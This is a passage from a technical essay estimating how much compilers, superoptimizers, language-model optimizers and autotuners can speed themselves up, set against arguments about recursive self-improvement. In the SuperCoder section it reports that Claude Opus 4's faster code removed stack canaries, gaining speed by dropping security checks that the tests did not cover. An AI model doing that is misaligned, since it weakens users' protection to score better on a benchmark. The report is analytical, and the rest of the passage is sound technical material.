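The time-limited compiler's speedups don't accumulate as bonds do. Bonds keep paying after the investor buys more, so any steady rate of reinvestment produces exponential growth, however slow. The compiler only translates its source, so it begins each round from the same unoptimized code, and its new speedup replaces the old one. A system that edits its own source could keep its gains. If it found another 20% on top of them each round, the equation would be *s*(*n*+1) = 1.2 *s*(*n*), and its speed would grow exponentially until improvements became harder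 to find.

In the comments on the post, the economist Robin Hanson objected that a loop in which each factor encourages the next need not produce accelerating growth. Yudkowsky agreed that such a loop can stall for a very long time if its output is flat or bounded, and said this was why self-optimizing compilers don't take off. He considered EURISKO, a 1980s program that modified its own rules (covered in a later section), a more interesting case.

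### Giving the compiler a profile of itself

Developers can still get more out of self-application by giving the compiler information that its source code doesn't contain. A compiler working from source alone has to guess which way each branch usually goes. Profile-guided optimization (PGO) replaces these guesses with counts. The developer builds a version of the program with counters in it, runs it on typical work, and compiles the program again. The compiler then uses the counts to decide which functions to inline and which pieces of code to place side by side.

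A compiler can be optimized using measurements of its own execution. GCC has a build command that does this. It first builds an initial (stage 1) compiler, then uses that to build a version of GCC that counts how often parts of its code run. This version compiles GCC as a training run, and the build then uses those counts to optimize the final compiler. According to GCC's guide, this makes compiling C programs about 7% faster, though that figure dates from GCC 3.3, released in 2003.

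In a newer measurement, the academic group behind *Performance Regression in LLVM* used its seven Clang releases to compile Clang 12, with 20 processor cores and ten repetitions. The group reported later in the same forum thread that the median time was 479.9 seconds with LLVM 8 and 471.6 seconds with LLVM 20, a speedup of less than 1.02 over about six years.

The post doesn't make clear what the group timed. Taken literally, it gives the time each release took to compile Clang 12's source, in which case newer releases could be faster because their own code is better or because they do less work. But the post also calls Clang the "target", the group's word for the SPEC programs that it compiled with each release and then ran. If Clang was a target in that sense, the group built a copy of Clang 12 with each release and timed the copies doing the same job, so the figures measure the quality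 of the code each release generates.

The evidence suggests that the group timed the copies. The slowest and fastest medians are only 2% apart, which would be a coincidence if they came from seven different compilers, since the compilers' passes changed a good deal over those years. If so, six years of LLVM development made this one compiler about 0.3% faster a year. The same releases showed a much larger gain on SPEC's `gcc` program at `-O2`, 16% in total. On either reading, the group did not use the resulting compilers to build another generation.

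Profile-guided optimization produced a far larger speedup than the six years of releases did. Using execution counts from the first 100 compilation commands of the Clang build, it cut the LLVM 20 time from 471.6 to 410.8 seconds, a speedup of 1.148. The speedup was already 1.141 with LLVM 10, so it has barely grown.

The group also tried AutoFDO, which samples an ordinary run of the program instead of running a slower version with counters. Its speedup fell from 1.10 with LLVM 8 to 1.06 with LLVM 18, and recovered only to 1.07 with LLVM 20. The group suspects that newer releases lose some of the debugging information that connects sampled machine code to lines of source code. If so, changes elsewhere in the compiler have made the profile less useful.

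### Rearranging the finished compiler

The largest measured gains come from BOLT, a post-link optimizer that Facebook engineers built. It rewrites a program after linking, the last step of a build. Linking joins the separately compiled files into one. BOLT records which branches a running program takes, then groups the frequently used blocks of code together, away from the rest.

This matters for large programs because the processor's fastest store of instructions is tiny. *BOLT*, Panchenko's slides from a talk on applying the tool to the Linux kernel, gives its size as 32 or 64 kilobytes. Clang's code was 55 megabytes in the build Facebook tested, and BOLT packed the frequently used parts into about 6.7 megabytes.

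*BOLT: A Practical Binary Optimizer for Data Centers and Beyond* (Panchenko et al., 2019) reports how long several versions of Clang and GCC took to do a full build of Clang. Some of the Clang versions also used link-time optimization (LTO), which lets the compiler optimize across files, but build errors ruled it out for GCC. According to the 2018 version of the paper, the baseline compilers had already compiled themselves, so the gains over them come on top of the one-time gain from bootstrapping.

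| Version | Clang 6 | GCC 8.2 |
|---|---|---|
| BOLT alone | 1.36 | 1.21 |
| PGO (with LTO for Clang) | 1.30 | 1.16 |
| All of these together | 1.49 | 1.24 |

The two techniques overlap because both use profiles to improve the placement of code, so after one has been applied, there is less left for the other to improve. If their effects on Clang were independent, the combined speedup would be about 1.77 (1.36 × 1.30), but the team measured 1.49. BOLT sped up the profile-guided version of Clang by 15% and that of GCC by 7.45%.

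The Clang column probably overstates PGO's gain somewhat, because the engineers both gathered its counts and tested it by building Clang. For BOLT they used a build of GCC as the training run, so its gain had to carry over to different source code.

BOLT could still improve Clang after PGO, partly because a compiler attaches its execution counts to source code before it has finished moving that code around. In one Clang function that ran 1.7 million times during the training run, the compiler had inserted a copy of a smaller function. One block of the smaller function ran often elsewhere in Clang but never in this copy, yet the compiler had placed it between two blocks that ran almost every time. BOLT works on the final machine code, so it could detect that this copy of the block never ran.

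Almost none of the gain comes from executing fewer instructions. Applied after PGO and LTO, BOLT cut taken branches in Clang by 44% but instructions by only 0.7%. In LLVM's tutorial *Optimizing Clang*, instruction-cache misses fell from 22 to 15 per thousand instructions, while the total number of instructions executed stayed about the same.

Gains of this size depend on the compiler, the processor and the profile. *From Profiling to Optimization* (2025) reports that on an ARM processor, PGO sped up the compiler in SPEC's 2017 suite by only 5.0% when GCC built it and 4.5% when Clang did.

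A second round would add little or nothing. How often a compiler takes each branch depends on its logic and on the code it is compiling, and a faster build changes neither. The improved compiler would therefore produce essentially the same counts, which would lead to the same choices. The sampling methods might gain slightly from a second profile, since their samples are imperfect and depend on the machine code. Running BOLT on itself would make it finish sooner, but it would still choose the same layouts.

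The improvement could speed up further work on the compiler, because its developers would wait less for their builds. If they spend 10% of their time waiting for compilations, as in the earlier example, a compiler that runs 1.49 times as fast lets them get about 3.4% more done, by Amdahl's law. If compiler research makes compiled code 1.5% faster each year, and that rate rises in proportion to the work done, it becomes about 1.55%. After ten years, the compiled code would be roughly half a percent faster than it would have been without the 49% speedup in the compiler.

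### Wirth's rule

Niklaus Wirth, the designer of the Pascal language, judged a compiler by how fast it compiled itself, and he tested every change to his compilers this way. *Oberon*, a memoir by his student Franz, describes how this worked in the late 1980s on the compiler for Oberon, a later language of Wirth's. An optimization could stay only if it sped up the compiler enough to make up for the time the compiler spent running and compiling the extra code.

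Suppose an optimization makes generated code 5% faster and adds 3% to the work of compiling. The compiler then takes 1.03/1.05, or about 98%, of the old time to compile itself, so Wirth would keep the optimization. If it added 8% to the work, the time would rise by almost 3%, and he would reject it.

Franz remembers the day Wirth applied the rule to the compiler's symbol table, which stored the names in a program in a sorted tree so that the compiler could find them quickly. Wirth decided that a typical stretch of a program had too few names to justify the tree and replaced it with a plain list. His doctoral students were horrified, but the new compiler was smaller and faster. Mössenböck adds that measurements showed procedures usually contained no more than ten names.

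Kent Dybvig and his student Bob Hieb adopted the same rule for Chez Scheme, a compiler for a dialect of Lisp, after noticing that their new optimizations saved the compiler more time than they took to run. Dybvig recalls in *The Development of Chez Scheme* that the rule ruled out several ideas, including an early optimizer for source code. In a newsgroup discussion of small optimizers, Langdale (1995) quotes another programmer who recalled that Vicky Markstein had proposed the rule at IBM.

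Chez Scheme also shows modest feedback between releases. For version 3, in 1989, the developers rewrote the part of the system that reads source text, replacing C with Scheme. They expected it to become slightly slower, but it became faster, partly because Scheme code is easy to tune, according to Dybvig. The next release allocated registers better, which sped up that part again and would not have done so if it were still written in C. As the compiler improved, the developers could write more of the system in Scheme, so later compiler improvements benefited more of the system.

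The rule selects optimizations by their effect on the compiler itself, but it doesn't make the next one easier to find. It measures both benefits and drawbacks as percentages, so a new optimization is no more likely to pass when the compiler is already twice as fast. People still have to think of the candidates, and progress stops when they run out of ones that pass.

The rule also favors optimizations that help compilers, which contain little numerical code. *A Forgotten Principle of Compiler Design* (Hague, 2012) makes this point about floating-point arithmetic, which the Oberon compiler barely used. Vectorization would probably fail the test too, although it accounts for many of the largest gains in numerical programs.

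LLVM doesn't follow the rule. In Kapoulkine's test, a decade of development slowed the compiler far more than it sped up the code it produced. That can still be worthwhile for users, who may run a program millions of times after compiling it once.

Wirth kept his Oberon compilers simple. Franz reports that on several machines they still produced better code than the manufacturers' own compilers, but that they fell behind on newer processors, mainly because they used a simpler method of assigning values to registers.

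### Specializing the specializer

Yoshihiko Futamura described a different form of self-application in 1971, using a specializer, also called a partial evaluator. A specializer takes a program with two inputs and a value for one of them. It does in advance all the work that depends only on that value, and returns a shorter program that needs only the other input. Given a program that raises *x* to the power *n*, and the value *n* = 3, it can return a program that computes *x* × *x* × *x*.

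An interpreter is also a program with two inputs, since it takes a source program and that program's data and carries out the source program one instruction at a time. Write `mix(p, a)` for the result of specializing program `p` to the known input `a`. Futamura's three equations, now called the Futamura projections, are:

```
target   = mix(interpreter, source)
compiler = mix(mix, interpreter)
cogen    = mix(mix, mix)
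```

In the first equation, `mix` specializes an interpreter to one source program. It does the interpreter's work of reading and decoding the source in advance. The resulting program does the source program's job directly, so `mix` has in effect compiled the source.

Compiling many programs this way means giving `mix` the same interpreter every time. Since the interpreter is a known input, the second equation specializes `mix` to it. The result takes a source program and returns its compiled form, so it is a compiler.

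Anyone who makes compilers for many languages repeats that step, specializing `mix` each time. The third equation therefore specializes `mix` to itself. This produces `cogen`, a compiler generator that turns an interpreter for any language into a compiler for that language.

Neil Jones, Peter Sestoft and Harald Søndergaard at the University of Copenhagen built a specializer called Mix to do this in practice. They developed it during 1984, aiming to apply it to itself and so produce compilers and a compiler generator automatically (Sestoft 1985).

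The projections give the running program a one-time speedup. UT Austin's *Partial Evaluation*, a set of notes based on the standard textbook, gives a rule of thumb that an interpreted program takes ten times as long to run as its compiled equivalent. The speedup from a particular specializer depends on how much of the interpreter's work it removes.

All of that speedup comes from the first projection. By the definition of `mix`, running `compiler` on a source program gives exactly `mix(interpreter, source)`, the same target program as before. The second and third projections can only save time spent producing targets and compilers. To get a faster target, someone has to write a better interpreter or specializer.

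The process also reaches a fixed point. For any program `p`, running `cogen` on `p` gives `mix(mix, p)`. If `p` is `mix`, the result is `mix(mix, mix)`, which is `cogen` again. Futamura noticed in 1983 that the compiler generator reproduces itself, according to Glück's *Is there a fourth Futamura projection?* (2009).

Robert Glück later produced the same program in a way that closely resembles GCC's bootstrap. He starts with any existing compiler generator, even a handmade one, and runs it on the specializer. He then runs the result on the specializer, and does the same with the new result. The existing generator affects how the intermediate programs are written, but the third result depends only on the specializer, just as GCC's stage 2 no longer depends on the old compiler. Glück reports in *Bootstrapping compiler generators from partial evaluators* that the three steps were faster than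 applying the specializer to itself as the third projection does. They also produced the same compiler generator that Carsten Gomard and Neil Jones had obtained with that method two decades earlier.

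## Superoptimization: how much better the best code is and what it costs to find

A compiler that compiles itself stops improving after one round, but a faster superoptimizer can try more instruction sequences in the same time and may find better code. A superoptimizer is the closest real equivalent to Yudkowsky's compiler that runs out of time, and the size of its search gives an estimate of the round gain *k*.

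A superoptimizer takes a short piece of machine code, called the target, and looks for the shortest or fastest sequence of instructions with the same effect. Bansal and Aiken (2006), in *Automatic Generation of Peephole Superoptimizers*, call the name an oxymoron, since an optimized program should already be optimal. In their view, ordinary compilers only improve code and produce the best version by accident, if at all.

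### Why no program can always find the best code

No perfect optimizer can exist. Among programs that read no input and print nothing, some stop and others run forever. A perfect optimizer would reduce every one that stops to an immediate exit, because that is the fastest program with the same behavior. It could not do this to a program that runs forever without changing what the program does. The optimizer's output would therefore show whether the original program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this in every case.

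Checking a proposed improvement has the same limit. No general procedure can decide whether two programs give the same output for every input, as Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) note in *SuperCoder*, a paper on language models discussed below.

Superoptimizers mostly avoid the problem by working on short pieces of code without loops. Such code always stops, and its registers can hold only finitely many values, so a program can in principle check whether two pieces are equivalent. For whole programs, nobody can compute how much better the best code is, so experiments can only give lower bounds on the possible improvement.

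### Massalin's search

The term comes from *Superoptimizer* (Massalin, 1987). Its main example is the sign function, which returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. A C compiler produced nine instructions for it on the Motorola 68020. Massalin estimated that most programmers would need eight and clever ones six. The superoptimizer found a four-instruction version.

The number *x* starts in register `d0`, and the answer ends up in `d1`. The program relies on the carry, a one-bit flag that becomes 1 when an addition overflows the register or a subtraction borrows.

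| Instruction | Effect | *x* = −5 | *x* = 0 | *x* = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `add.l d0,d0` | doubles `d0` and pushes its top bit, which marks negative numbers, into the carry | `d0` = −10, carry 1 | `d0` = 0, carry 0 | `d0` = 14, carry 0 |
| `subx.l d1,d1` | computes `d1` − `d1` − carry, which is −carry whatever `d1` held | `d1` = −1, carry 1 | `d1` = 0, carry 0 | `d1` = 0, carry 0 |
| `negx.l d0` | computes 0 − `d0` − carry, and leaves the carry at 1 unless *x* was 0 | `d0` = 9, carry 1 | `d0` = 0, carry 0 | `d0` = −14, carry 1 |
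| `addx.l d1,d1` | computes `d1` + `d1` + carry | `d1` = −1 | `d1` = 0 | `d1` = 1 |

The third instruction is there only for its effect on the carry, and nothing uses the number it leaves in `d0`. The program also has no conditional jumps, which are slow on many processors.

The superoptimizer found it by generating every sequence of one instruction from a permitted list, then every sequence of two, and so on, until one behaved like the target. Because it had already tried everything shorter, that sequence was the shortest version those instructions allowed.

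Most of the work goes into rejecting wrong candidates. Massalin's first version expressed each candidate's output as a logical formula and compared it with the target's. It tested about 40 candidates a second, enough to search programs of up to three instructions. The next version ran each candidate on a few well-chosen inputs. For the sign function, it tried −1000, 0 and 456, then every number from −1024 to 1024. Nearly all wrong candidates fail on the first or second input, so the program could now test 50,000 a second. A candidate that passes might still be wrong on some untested input, so Massalin checked the results by hand and had not yet found a wrong one.

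Massalin also pruned the search. If a shorter sequence has the same effect as some part of a candidate, the candidate can't be the shortest program. For example, copying X to Y and then Y back to X has the same effect as the first copy alone, so the superoptimizer skipped every candidate that contained this pair.

With both methods, Massalin's superoptimizer could find programs of 12 instructions in several hours. Most later enumerators could not reach that length, and it did so only because it chose from so few instructions. Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012) note in *Stochastic Superoptimization* that Massalin had to restrict the search to between 10 and 15 kinds of instruction. At 50,000 candidates a second, a five-hour search covers 900 million candidates, which allows fewer than six choices for each of the 12 positions.

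### What one more instruction costs

If a superoptimizer can choose from *c* instructions at each position, there are *c*^*L* sequences of length *L*. If it tests *v* candidates a second for *T* seconds, the longest sequences it can cover have length

*L* = log(*vT*) / log(*c*).

A modern processor has around 1,000 possible instructions (*c*) once the choice of registers is included. At 500,000 candidates a second, searching all sequences of two instructions takes 2 seconds, three takes 33 minutes, four takes 23 days and five takes 63 years.

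Making the superoptimizer *s* times as fast adds log(*s*)/log(*c*) instructions to its reach. With *c* = 1,000, doubling its speed adds log 2 / log 1,000, or about 0.1 instructions, so it takes about ten doublings to cover sequences one instruction longer.

Bansal and Aiken counted the search space for Intel's x86 processors and found 5,453 possible single instructions, 29 million pairs and 162 billion triples. They treated sequences that differ only in their choice of registers as the same, and dropped instructions that a more efficient one could replace. That left 644 single instructions, 1.2 million pairs and 3.11 billion triples. This cut the number of triples 52-fold, but each extra instruction still multiplies the search by about 2,000. At their speed of 500,000 candidates a second, searching all the triples takes about 1.7 hours on one processor, and sequences of four would take at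 least six months.

These numbers can be used to estimate how much a superoptimizer could gain by optimizing itself. Suppose that searching sequences one instruction longer would make its own code 10% faster. That is generous, since all the rules Bansal and Aiken learned from searching sequences of up to three instructions sped up whole programs by only 1% to 5%. Each extra instruction makes the search take 1,000 times as long, so if the first round of self-optimization makes the superoptimizer 5% faster, the next search reaches only log 1.05 / log 1,000, or 0.007, instructions further. That makes the superoptimizer about 0.07% faster, so the round gain *k* is 0.07/5, or about 0.014. For *k* to reach 1, searching one instruction further would have to make the superoptimizer 1,000 times as fast.

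A superoptimizer can also use its earlier results to speed up later searches. Massalin's superoptimizer could find short equivalent sequences and use them to prune its longer searches. Bansal and Aiken did the same with a table of optimal pairs when they optimized programs for size, which improved the reduction in the search at length three from 52-fold to about 60-fold. That gain lets the search handle sequences only about 0.02 instructions longer.

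### Better ways to search

People got much further by changing the search than they could have by running it faster.

The results of one search can be reused in many programs. Granlund and Kenner (1992), in *Eliminating Branches using a Superoptimizer and the GNU C Compiler*, built the GNU superoptimizer and used it to search for the shortest code for 16 common comparisons, such as whether one number is at least as large as another, on IBM's RS/6000 processor. The obvious method without a jump took six or seven cycles, longer than code with a jump, and IBM researchers had advised against it. The superoptimizer found sequences of at most three instructions for all 16, though some of the processor's architects had believed that many of these sequences did not exist. Granlund and Kenner added the patterns to GCC, so every later program compiled for that machine could use them without any search.

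Denali, which Joshi, Nelson and Randall published in 2002, repeatedly applies equations supplied by an expert, such as *x* × 2 = *x* + *x*, to the target, so every candidate it produces has the same meaning. It stores the results in an e-graph, which groups equal expressions and shares their common parts. If one half of a calculation has three equal forms and the other half has four, the e-graph stores seven forms to represent twelve versions of the whole. According to *Numerical Superoptimization for Library Learning* (2026), Denali was the first superoptimizer built this way.

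This approach can handle longer programs and more kinds of instruction than enumeration can, but it can find only optimizations that follow from the equations. Schkufza and colleagues doubt that any set of rules written by experts would cover all the interesting optimizations.

Bansal and Aiken returned to enumeration but used a single search for many targets. Their program collected short instruction sequences from compiled software, ran each on two random machine states, and stored it under a hash of the results. It then enumerated every sequence of up to three instructions, ran each on the same two states, and looked up the hash of its results. If a candidate matched a stored sequence, the program ran more tests and then used a logic solver to check that the two were equivalent. Unlike Massalin, Bansal and Aiken found a number of pairs that passed the tests but failed this check.

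The result was a database of about 2,100 rules for making code faster, each replacing a sequence of up to six instructions. Applying it to a whole program took less than two seconds. On six small array-processing loops, the rules made code from GCC 3.2.3 between 1.7 and 10 times as fast. Some of the largest gains came from vector instructions, which that version of GCC did not appear to use at all but later compilers did. On SPEC's integer programs, the speedup was 1% to 5%, and less than 1% when Intel's compiler had produced the code.

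A small number of rules, each firing more than 1,000 times, made about 65% of all the replacements in the SPEC programs, while 474 rules fired ten times or fewer. A database trained only on SPEC still contained 97% of the optimizations that the system could find for the Firefox browser.

STOKE, built by Schkufza and colleagues, samples instruction sequences instead of trying them all. It starts from a piece of code and makes random changes, such as replacing an instruction, changing an operand or swapping two lines. It scores each version by adding a penalty for wrong answers to an estimate of running time. STOKE always keeps a change that lowers the score, and it keeps one that raises the score by *d* with probability e^(−0.1*d*), or 37% of the time when *d* is 10. Accepting some bad changes lets the search move past code that no single change would improve.

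The penalty counts how many bits of the output are wrong on a set of test inputs, so code that is almost right scores better than code that is completely wrong. This lets the search build a correct program piece by piece. One phase starts from random instructions and looks only for correct code, and another speeds up code that is already correct. A logic solver then checks the best candidates.

The best-known result is for OpenSSL's routine for Montgomery multiplication, a step in cryptography. After 30 minutes for each phase on a cluster of 40 machines, STOKE produced an 11-instruction version that ran 1.6 times as fast as GCC's `-O3` code and slightly faster than an expert's handwritten version. STOKE's version computes a 128-bit product with one instruction, where GCC's uses four smaller multiplications. Schkufza and colleagues report that no series of small improvements leads from GCC's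 version to STOKE's.

An exhaustive search could not have found this 11-instruction program. STOKE drew on nearly 400 kinds of instruction, which gives about 4 × 10^28 possible sequences of 11, before counting the choice of registers. Search time grows exponentially with program length when a search must try every program, but a search can avoid this if partly correct programs lead it toward correct ones. STOKE fails when partly correct programs are misleading. It couldn't build a correct program from scratch for rounding a number up to the next power of two, because the right answer has a single 1 bit, and a program that always returns zero gets every other bit right.

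Both of these later systems did poorly on loops. On a loop that doubles each number in a linked list, STOKE and Bansal and Aiken's rules improved the code inside the loop, but the resulting programs still wrote their place in the list to memory on every iteration instead of keeping it in a register. GCC routinely keeps it in a register, and STOKE's version ran slower than GCC's.

### Superoptimizing LLVM

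Souper and Minotaur work on LLVM's intermediate representation instead of machine code, so other compiler passes can build on what they find.

*Souper* (Sasnauskas, Ketema and colleagues, 2017) reports a test of the optimizer on LLVM's own source code, the closest any of these projects came to self-application. For each integer value that a program computes, Souper collects the instructions that lead to it and any facts implied by the branches around it, then uses a solver to look for a way to compute the same value with less work. In this test, Souper only replaced calculations with constants, which should almost never do harm.

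Souper found about 7,900 distinct optimizations while compiling LLVM and applied them 85,000 times. The resulting copy of Clang was 4.4% smaller but 2% slower. The team did not know why it was slower, and noted that earlier versions of Souper had produced speedups. Most of the size saving seems to have come from proving that internal error checks could never fail. When the team compiled Clang without those checks, Souper saved only about 0.6 megabytes instead of 2.9.

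With a more powerful setting, the superoptimized compiler failed 92 of about 17,000 tests. The team suspected the cause was undefined operations in LLVM's own code, which Souper assumes never happen, but had not confirmed this.

The build took 88 minutes with Souper and 13 without it. Repeating it with Souper's stored results took 14 minutes. Even if the superoptimized compiler had been 10% faster, the 88-minute build would have been only about a minute shorter, because most of the time went to queries to a solver that Souper hadn't optimized.

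The overall score on SPEC's 2006 integer programs was 36.3 without Souper and 36.0 with it. Five programs ran faster with Souper and seven ran slower. Some of Souper's replacements changed which functions LLVM inlined, and these side effects were larger than the savings from the replacements themselves.

Souper has probably been more useful as a source of ideas for compiler developers. A team working with Microsoft's compiler ran it on 15,846 code fragments from the Windows kernel and found more efficient versions of 935. The team rewrote 40 of the most common improvements in general form, proved them correct and added them to the compiler by hand. These changes shrank the kernel by about 0.1% and Windows 10 as a whole by about 0.02%.

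Sasnauskas and colleagues remark that Souper has less left to find each time developers add one of its suggestions to a compiler. But new opportunities keep arriving. Regehr, who worked on both Souper and Minotaur, points out that newer languages such as Rust and Julia also compile through LLVM, and that changes to the rules of LLVM's intermediate representation invalidate some old optimizations and allow new ones.

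*Minotaur* (Liu, Mada and Regehr, 2023) extended the method to vector instructions, floating-point arithmetic and memory. It generates candidates with the constants left blank, and a solver fills them in and proves the result correct. In a loop from the gzip compression program, LLVM's code reversed a block of 32 characters, compared each with a period, and reversed the results. Minotaur removed both reversals, which cut the processor's internal operations from 13 to 3. It also found that LLVM, in 2024, did not simplify a test of whether *x* − *y* is greater than zero to the equivalent test of whether *x* is greater than *y*.

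| Code | Speedup on Intel | Speedup on AMD | Build time on Intel with empty cache | Normal build time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMP, a library for very large numbers | 1.073 | 1.065 | 440 minutes | under 1 minute |
| libYUV, an image library | 1.022 | 1.029 | 2,196 minutes | under 1 minute |
| SPEC CPU 2017, C and C++ programs | 1.015 | 1.012 | 2,337 minutes | 3 minutes |

The SPEC build took 39 hours on a 20-core machine, or about 780 core-hours, and cut the programs' running time by 1.5%. The programs would have to run for more than 50,000 core-hours to recover that time. Storing the search results reduces the extra time for later builds to 3%, so the search makes sense for code that millions of people run.

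Looking at larger pieces of code didn't solve the problem. When Liu and colleagues varied how many steps back Minotaur traced each instruction's inputs, it found more optimizations up to six steps and fewer beyond that, because the solver ran out of time on the larger pieces.

The team reported 15 of Minotaur's findings to LLVM's developers. By the time of the paper, the developers had implemented six, were reviewing patches for four and were discussing the other five. A faster search doesn't save the time people spend deciding whether each finding is worth adding.

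### AlphaDev and the search that matched it

*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) introduced AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system that learned to write machine code by trial and error. It adds one instruction at a time and is rewarded for programs that are correct and fast. Its best-known results are routines that sort three, four or five numbers, which larger sorting programs call repeatedly. According to Google DeepMind (2023), the improved sorting library was up to 70% faster on short lists and about 1.7% faster on lists of more than 250,000 items.

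In *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023), a plain C++ routine for sorting three numbers, compiled by Clang 15, was 1.06 times as fast as AlphaDev's after subtracting the time for reading the test data. This is one run of one benchmark, but it suggests that part of AlphaDev's advantage came from the choice of routines it was compared with.

Ullrich and Hack (2025), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, returned to enumeration. They used A* search, which explores the most promising partial programs first, and added rules for discarding partial programs, including some rules that never exclude the best solution. On a notebook, their program found the routines about 100 times faster than AlphaDev, which had used a cluster of Google's AI chips. They could also list every correct routine for short lists, prove the minimum length of the routine for four numbers, and find a faster routine for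 longer lists by sampling. A learning system can't prove a minimum length, because failing to find a shorter routine doesn't show that none exists.

The learned system reached the result first, and people who understood the problem then found a way to reach it with much less computation. Sorting a few numbers suits enumeration particularly well because the programs are short and easy to test. The result is weaker evidence about longer code, where no one can enumerate the possibilities.

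### Language models as superoptimizers

Wei and colleagues tested language models on longer code. They collected 8,072 programs from programming contests, averaging 130 lines of assembly (a readable form of machine code) and including loops. They gave each model the C source and GCC's `-O3` output and asked for a faster version. If the answer failed any test or ran more slowly, they counted the speedup as 1, as though the user had kept GCC's version.

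The best of 23 existing models, Claude Opus 4, passed the tests on 51.5% of the 200 evaluation programs, with an average speedup of 1.43. Training a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, with a reward equal to the measured speedup when all tests passed and zero otherwise raised its pass rate from 61.4% to 95.0% and its average speedup from 1.10 to 1.46, with a median of 1.35. The trained model, SuperCoder, produced no code that compiled when it was not given GCC's output to start from.

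These gains are not directly comparable with Minotaur's, because SuperCoder's code only has to pass tests. The tests ran 96.2% of the lines in each program, but passing them doesn't prove that the code is correct on other inputs. Wei and colleagues found nine kinds of change in Claude Opus 4's code, one of which was the removal of stack canaries, which detect certain attacks. The code is faster partly because it does less checking, and a compiler may not make that choice on its own. The contest programs are also small and were probably never tuned, so they had more room for improvement than SPEC or libYUV.

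SuperCoder also includes a rare measurement of how much extra search helps. When the model wrote eight versions of each program and kept the fastest correct one, the average speedup rose from 1.46 to 1.93. Eight times the work made the speedup 1.32 times as large, a gain of about 10% for each doubling. If a model could speed up its own software this easily, and used the time saved to make more attempts, *k* would be log 1.10 / log 2, or about 0.13. That is roughly ten times the estimate for enumeration, but the total speedup would still level off at about 1.55 instead of 1.46. The estimate is probably too high, because engineers have already tuned the software that runs language models.

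Later results are more modest. In *Agentic Code Optimization via Compiler-LLM Cooperation* (2026), an agent that edited only assembly achieved a geometric mean speedup of 1.03×. Most programs ran at about the same speed, but a few ran much faster when the model found a better high-level method. Only 48.3% of the individual assembly rewrites were correct.

Other recent work uses language models for jobs that Souper and Minotaur left to people. A superoptimizer usually finds a specific case, such as a rewrite for one constant and one number size, and a developer has to work out the general rule. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (2026) uses language models for this step. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) combines them with Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to show that LLVM's rewrites are correct.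 *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (2026) tests the final step, implementing the optimization, on 19 requests from LLVM's developers and checks that the new rule is safe and improves code.

If agents become good at all three, developers could add new rewrites much faster. That would remove the labor shortage that Robison and others blamed for slow progress in compilers. It would not by itself make the rewrites more valuable, and Minotaur's SPEC result suggests that the rewrites current searches can find speed up mature programs by 1% or 2%.

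### How much headroom there is

The speedups fall steadily as the code gets larger and better tuned.

| System | Short routines | Tuned libraries | Whole programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and Aiken | 1.7 to 10 | | 1.01 to 1.05 |
| STOKE | 1.6 (Montgomery multiplication) | | |
| Souper | | | 0.98 (Clang), 0.99 (SPEC) |
| Minotaur | | 1.02 to 1.07 | 1.01 to 1.02 |
| SuperCoder | 1.46 (contest programs) | | |

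Amdahl's law explains part of the decline. A large program spreads its running time over thousands of routines, so a superoptimizer has to improve many of them to speed up the whole program much.

Large programs also spend much of their time waiting for data and instructions to arrive from memory, and removing an addition doesn't shorten that wait. BOLT sped up Clang mainly by reducing such waits, which none of these superoptimizers tries to do.

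The third reason is that people have already worked on the test programs. Liu and colleagues think that years of manual tuning had already made most of the improvements Minotaur could have found in libYUV. Compiler developers have given SPEC similar attention. Ordinary software may have more room for improvement, as the contest programs suggest, though fewer people would benefit from each improvement.

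The gain of a few percent on whole programs is therefore what a search can find by rewriting small pieces while keeping the program's overall method. Changing the order in which a loop visits its data, as blocking does in matrix multiplication, can gain far more. Autotuners search for such changes by running each version.

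## Autotuning: searching over versions of a program by running them

An autotuner doesn't need to prove that the versions it times are correct, because a person built its generator to produce only versions that do the same job. It can therefore try large changes, such as visiting the data in a new order, that a search over short instruction sequences never reaches.

### One calculation, many programs

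Matrix multiplication is the standard test case. To multiply two square tables of numbers, A and B, a program computes each entry of the result C by pairing a row of A with a column of B and adding up the products:

```
for each row i of A:
    for each column j of B:
        for each position k along that row and column:
            add A[i][k] × B[k][j] to C[i][j]
```

The three loops can go in any of six orders. Leiserson (2018), in *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, a lecture for an MIT course on making programs fast, timed all six on 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. All six do the same arithmetic, but the order above took 1,156 seconds, the fastest (i, k, j) took 178, and the slowest (j, k, i) took 3,057.

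The difference comes from how the processor reads memory. It fetches data in lines of 64 bytes, enough for eight numbers, and C stores a matrix row by row. In the best order, the innermost loop moves along rows and uses all eight numbers in each line. In the worst order, it moves down columns, so each step moves 4,096 numbers ahead in memory and needs a different line.

Blocking, also called tiling, reduces the traffic further, as it did in matrix300. To compute one row of C, which has 4,096 entries, the plain loops touch about 16.8 million numbers, because they need the whole of B. A tiled program touches only about 528,000 to compute a 64-by-64 tile of C, which has the same number of entries. If the tile is too large, it overflows the cache, and if it is too small, the program spends too much time on loop overhead. Unrolling the inner loops reduces that overhead, but too much unrolling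 makes the code too big for the processor's instruction cache. The best tile size and amount of unrolling therefore depend on the sizes of the caches and the number of registers, which vary between processors.

### From Python loops to tuned code

Leiserson then improved the program step by step on a server with 18 cores.

| Version | Time (seconds) | Factor gained | Who supplied the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
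| Loops in Python | 21,042 | | |
| Same loops in Java | 2,387 | 8.81 | a person rewrote them, a compiler translated them |
| Same loops in C | 1,156 | 2.07 | a person rewrote them, a compiler translated them |
| Best loop order | 178 | 6.50 | a person |
| `-O2` | 54.6 | 3.25 | the compiler |
| All 18 cores | 3.04 | 17.97 | a person marked the loop, the hardware did the rest |
| Tiling | 1.79 | 1.70 | a person, who found the tile size by trial |
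| Recursive tiling | 1.30 | 1.38 | a person, who found the smallest size by trial |
| Flags for vector instructions | 0.70 | 1.87 | the compiler |
| Handwritten vector code and other changes | 0.39 | 1.76 | a person, after many timed attempts |

The last version ran 53,292 times as fast as the first. Changing the language contributed a factor of about 18, the extra cores another 18, and hand-written changes to the loops and vector code about 27. The compiler's flags contributed a factor of 6.1, which is between the ratios of 3.3 and 8.1 that Scott measured for optimized against unoptimized code.

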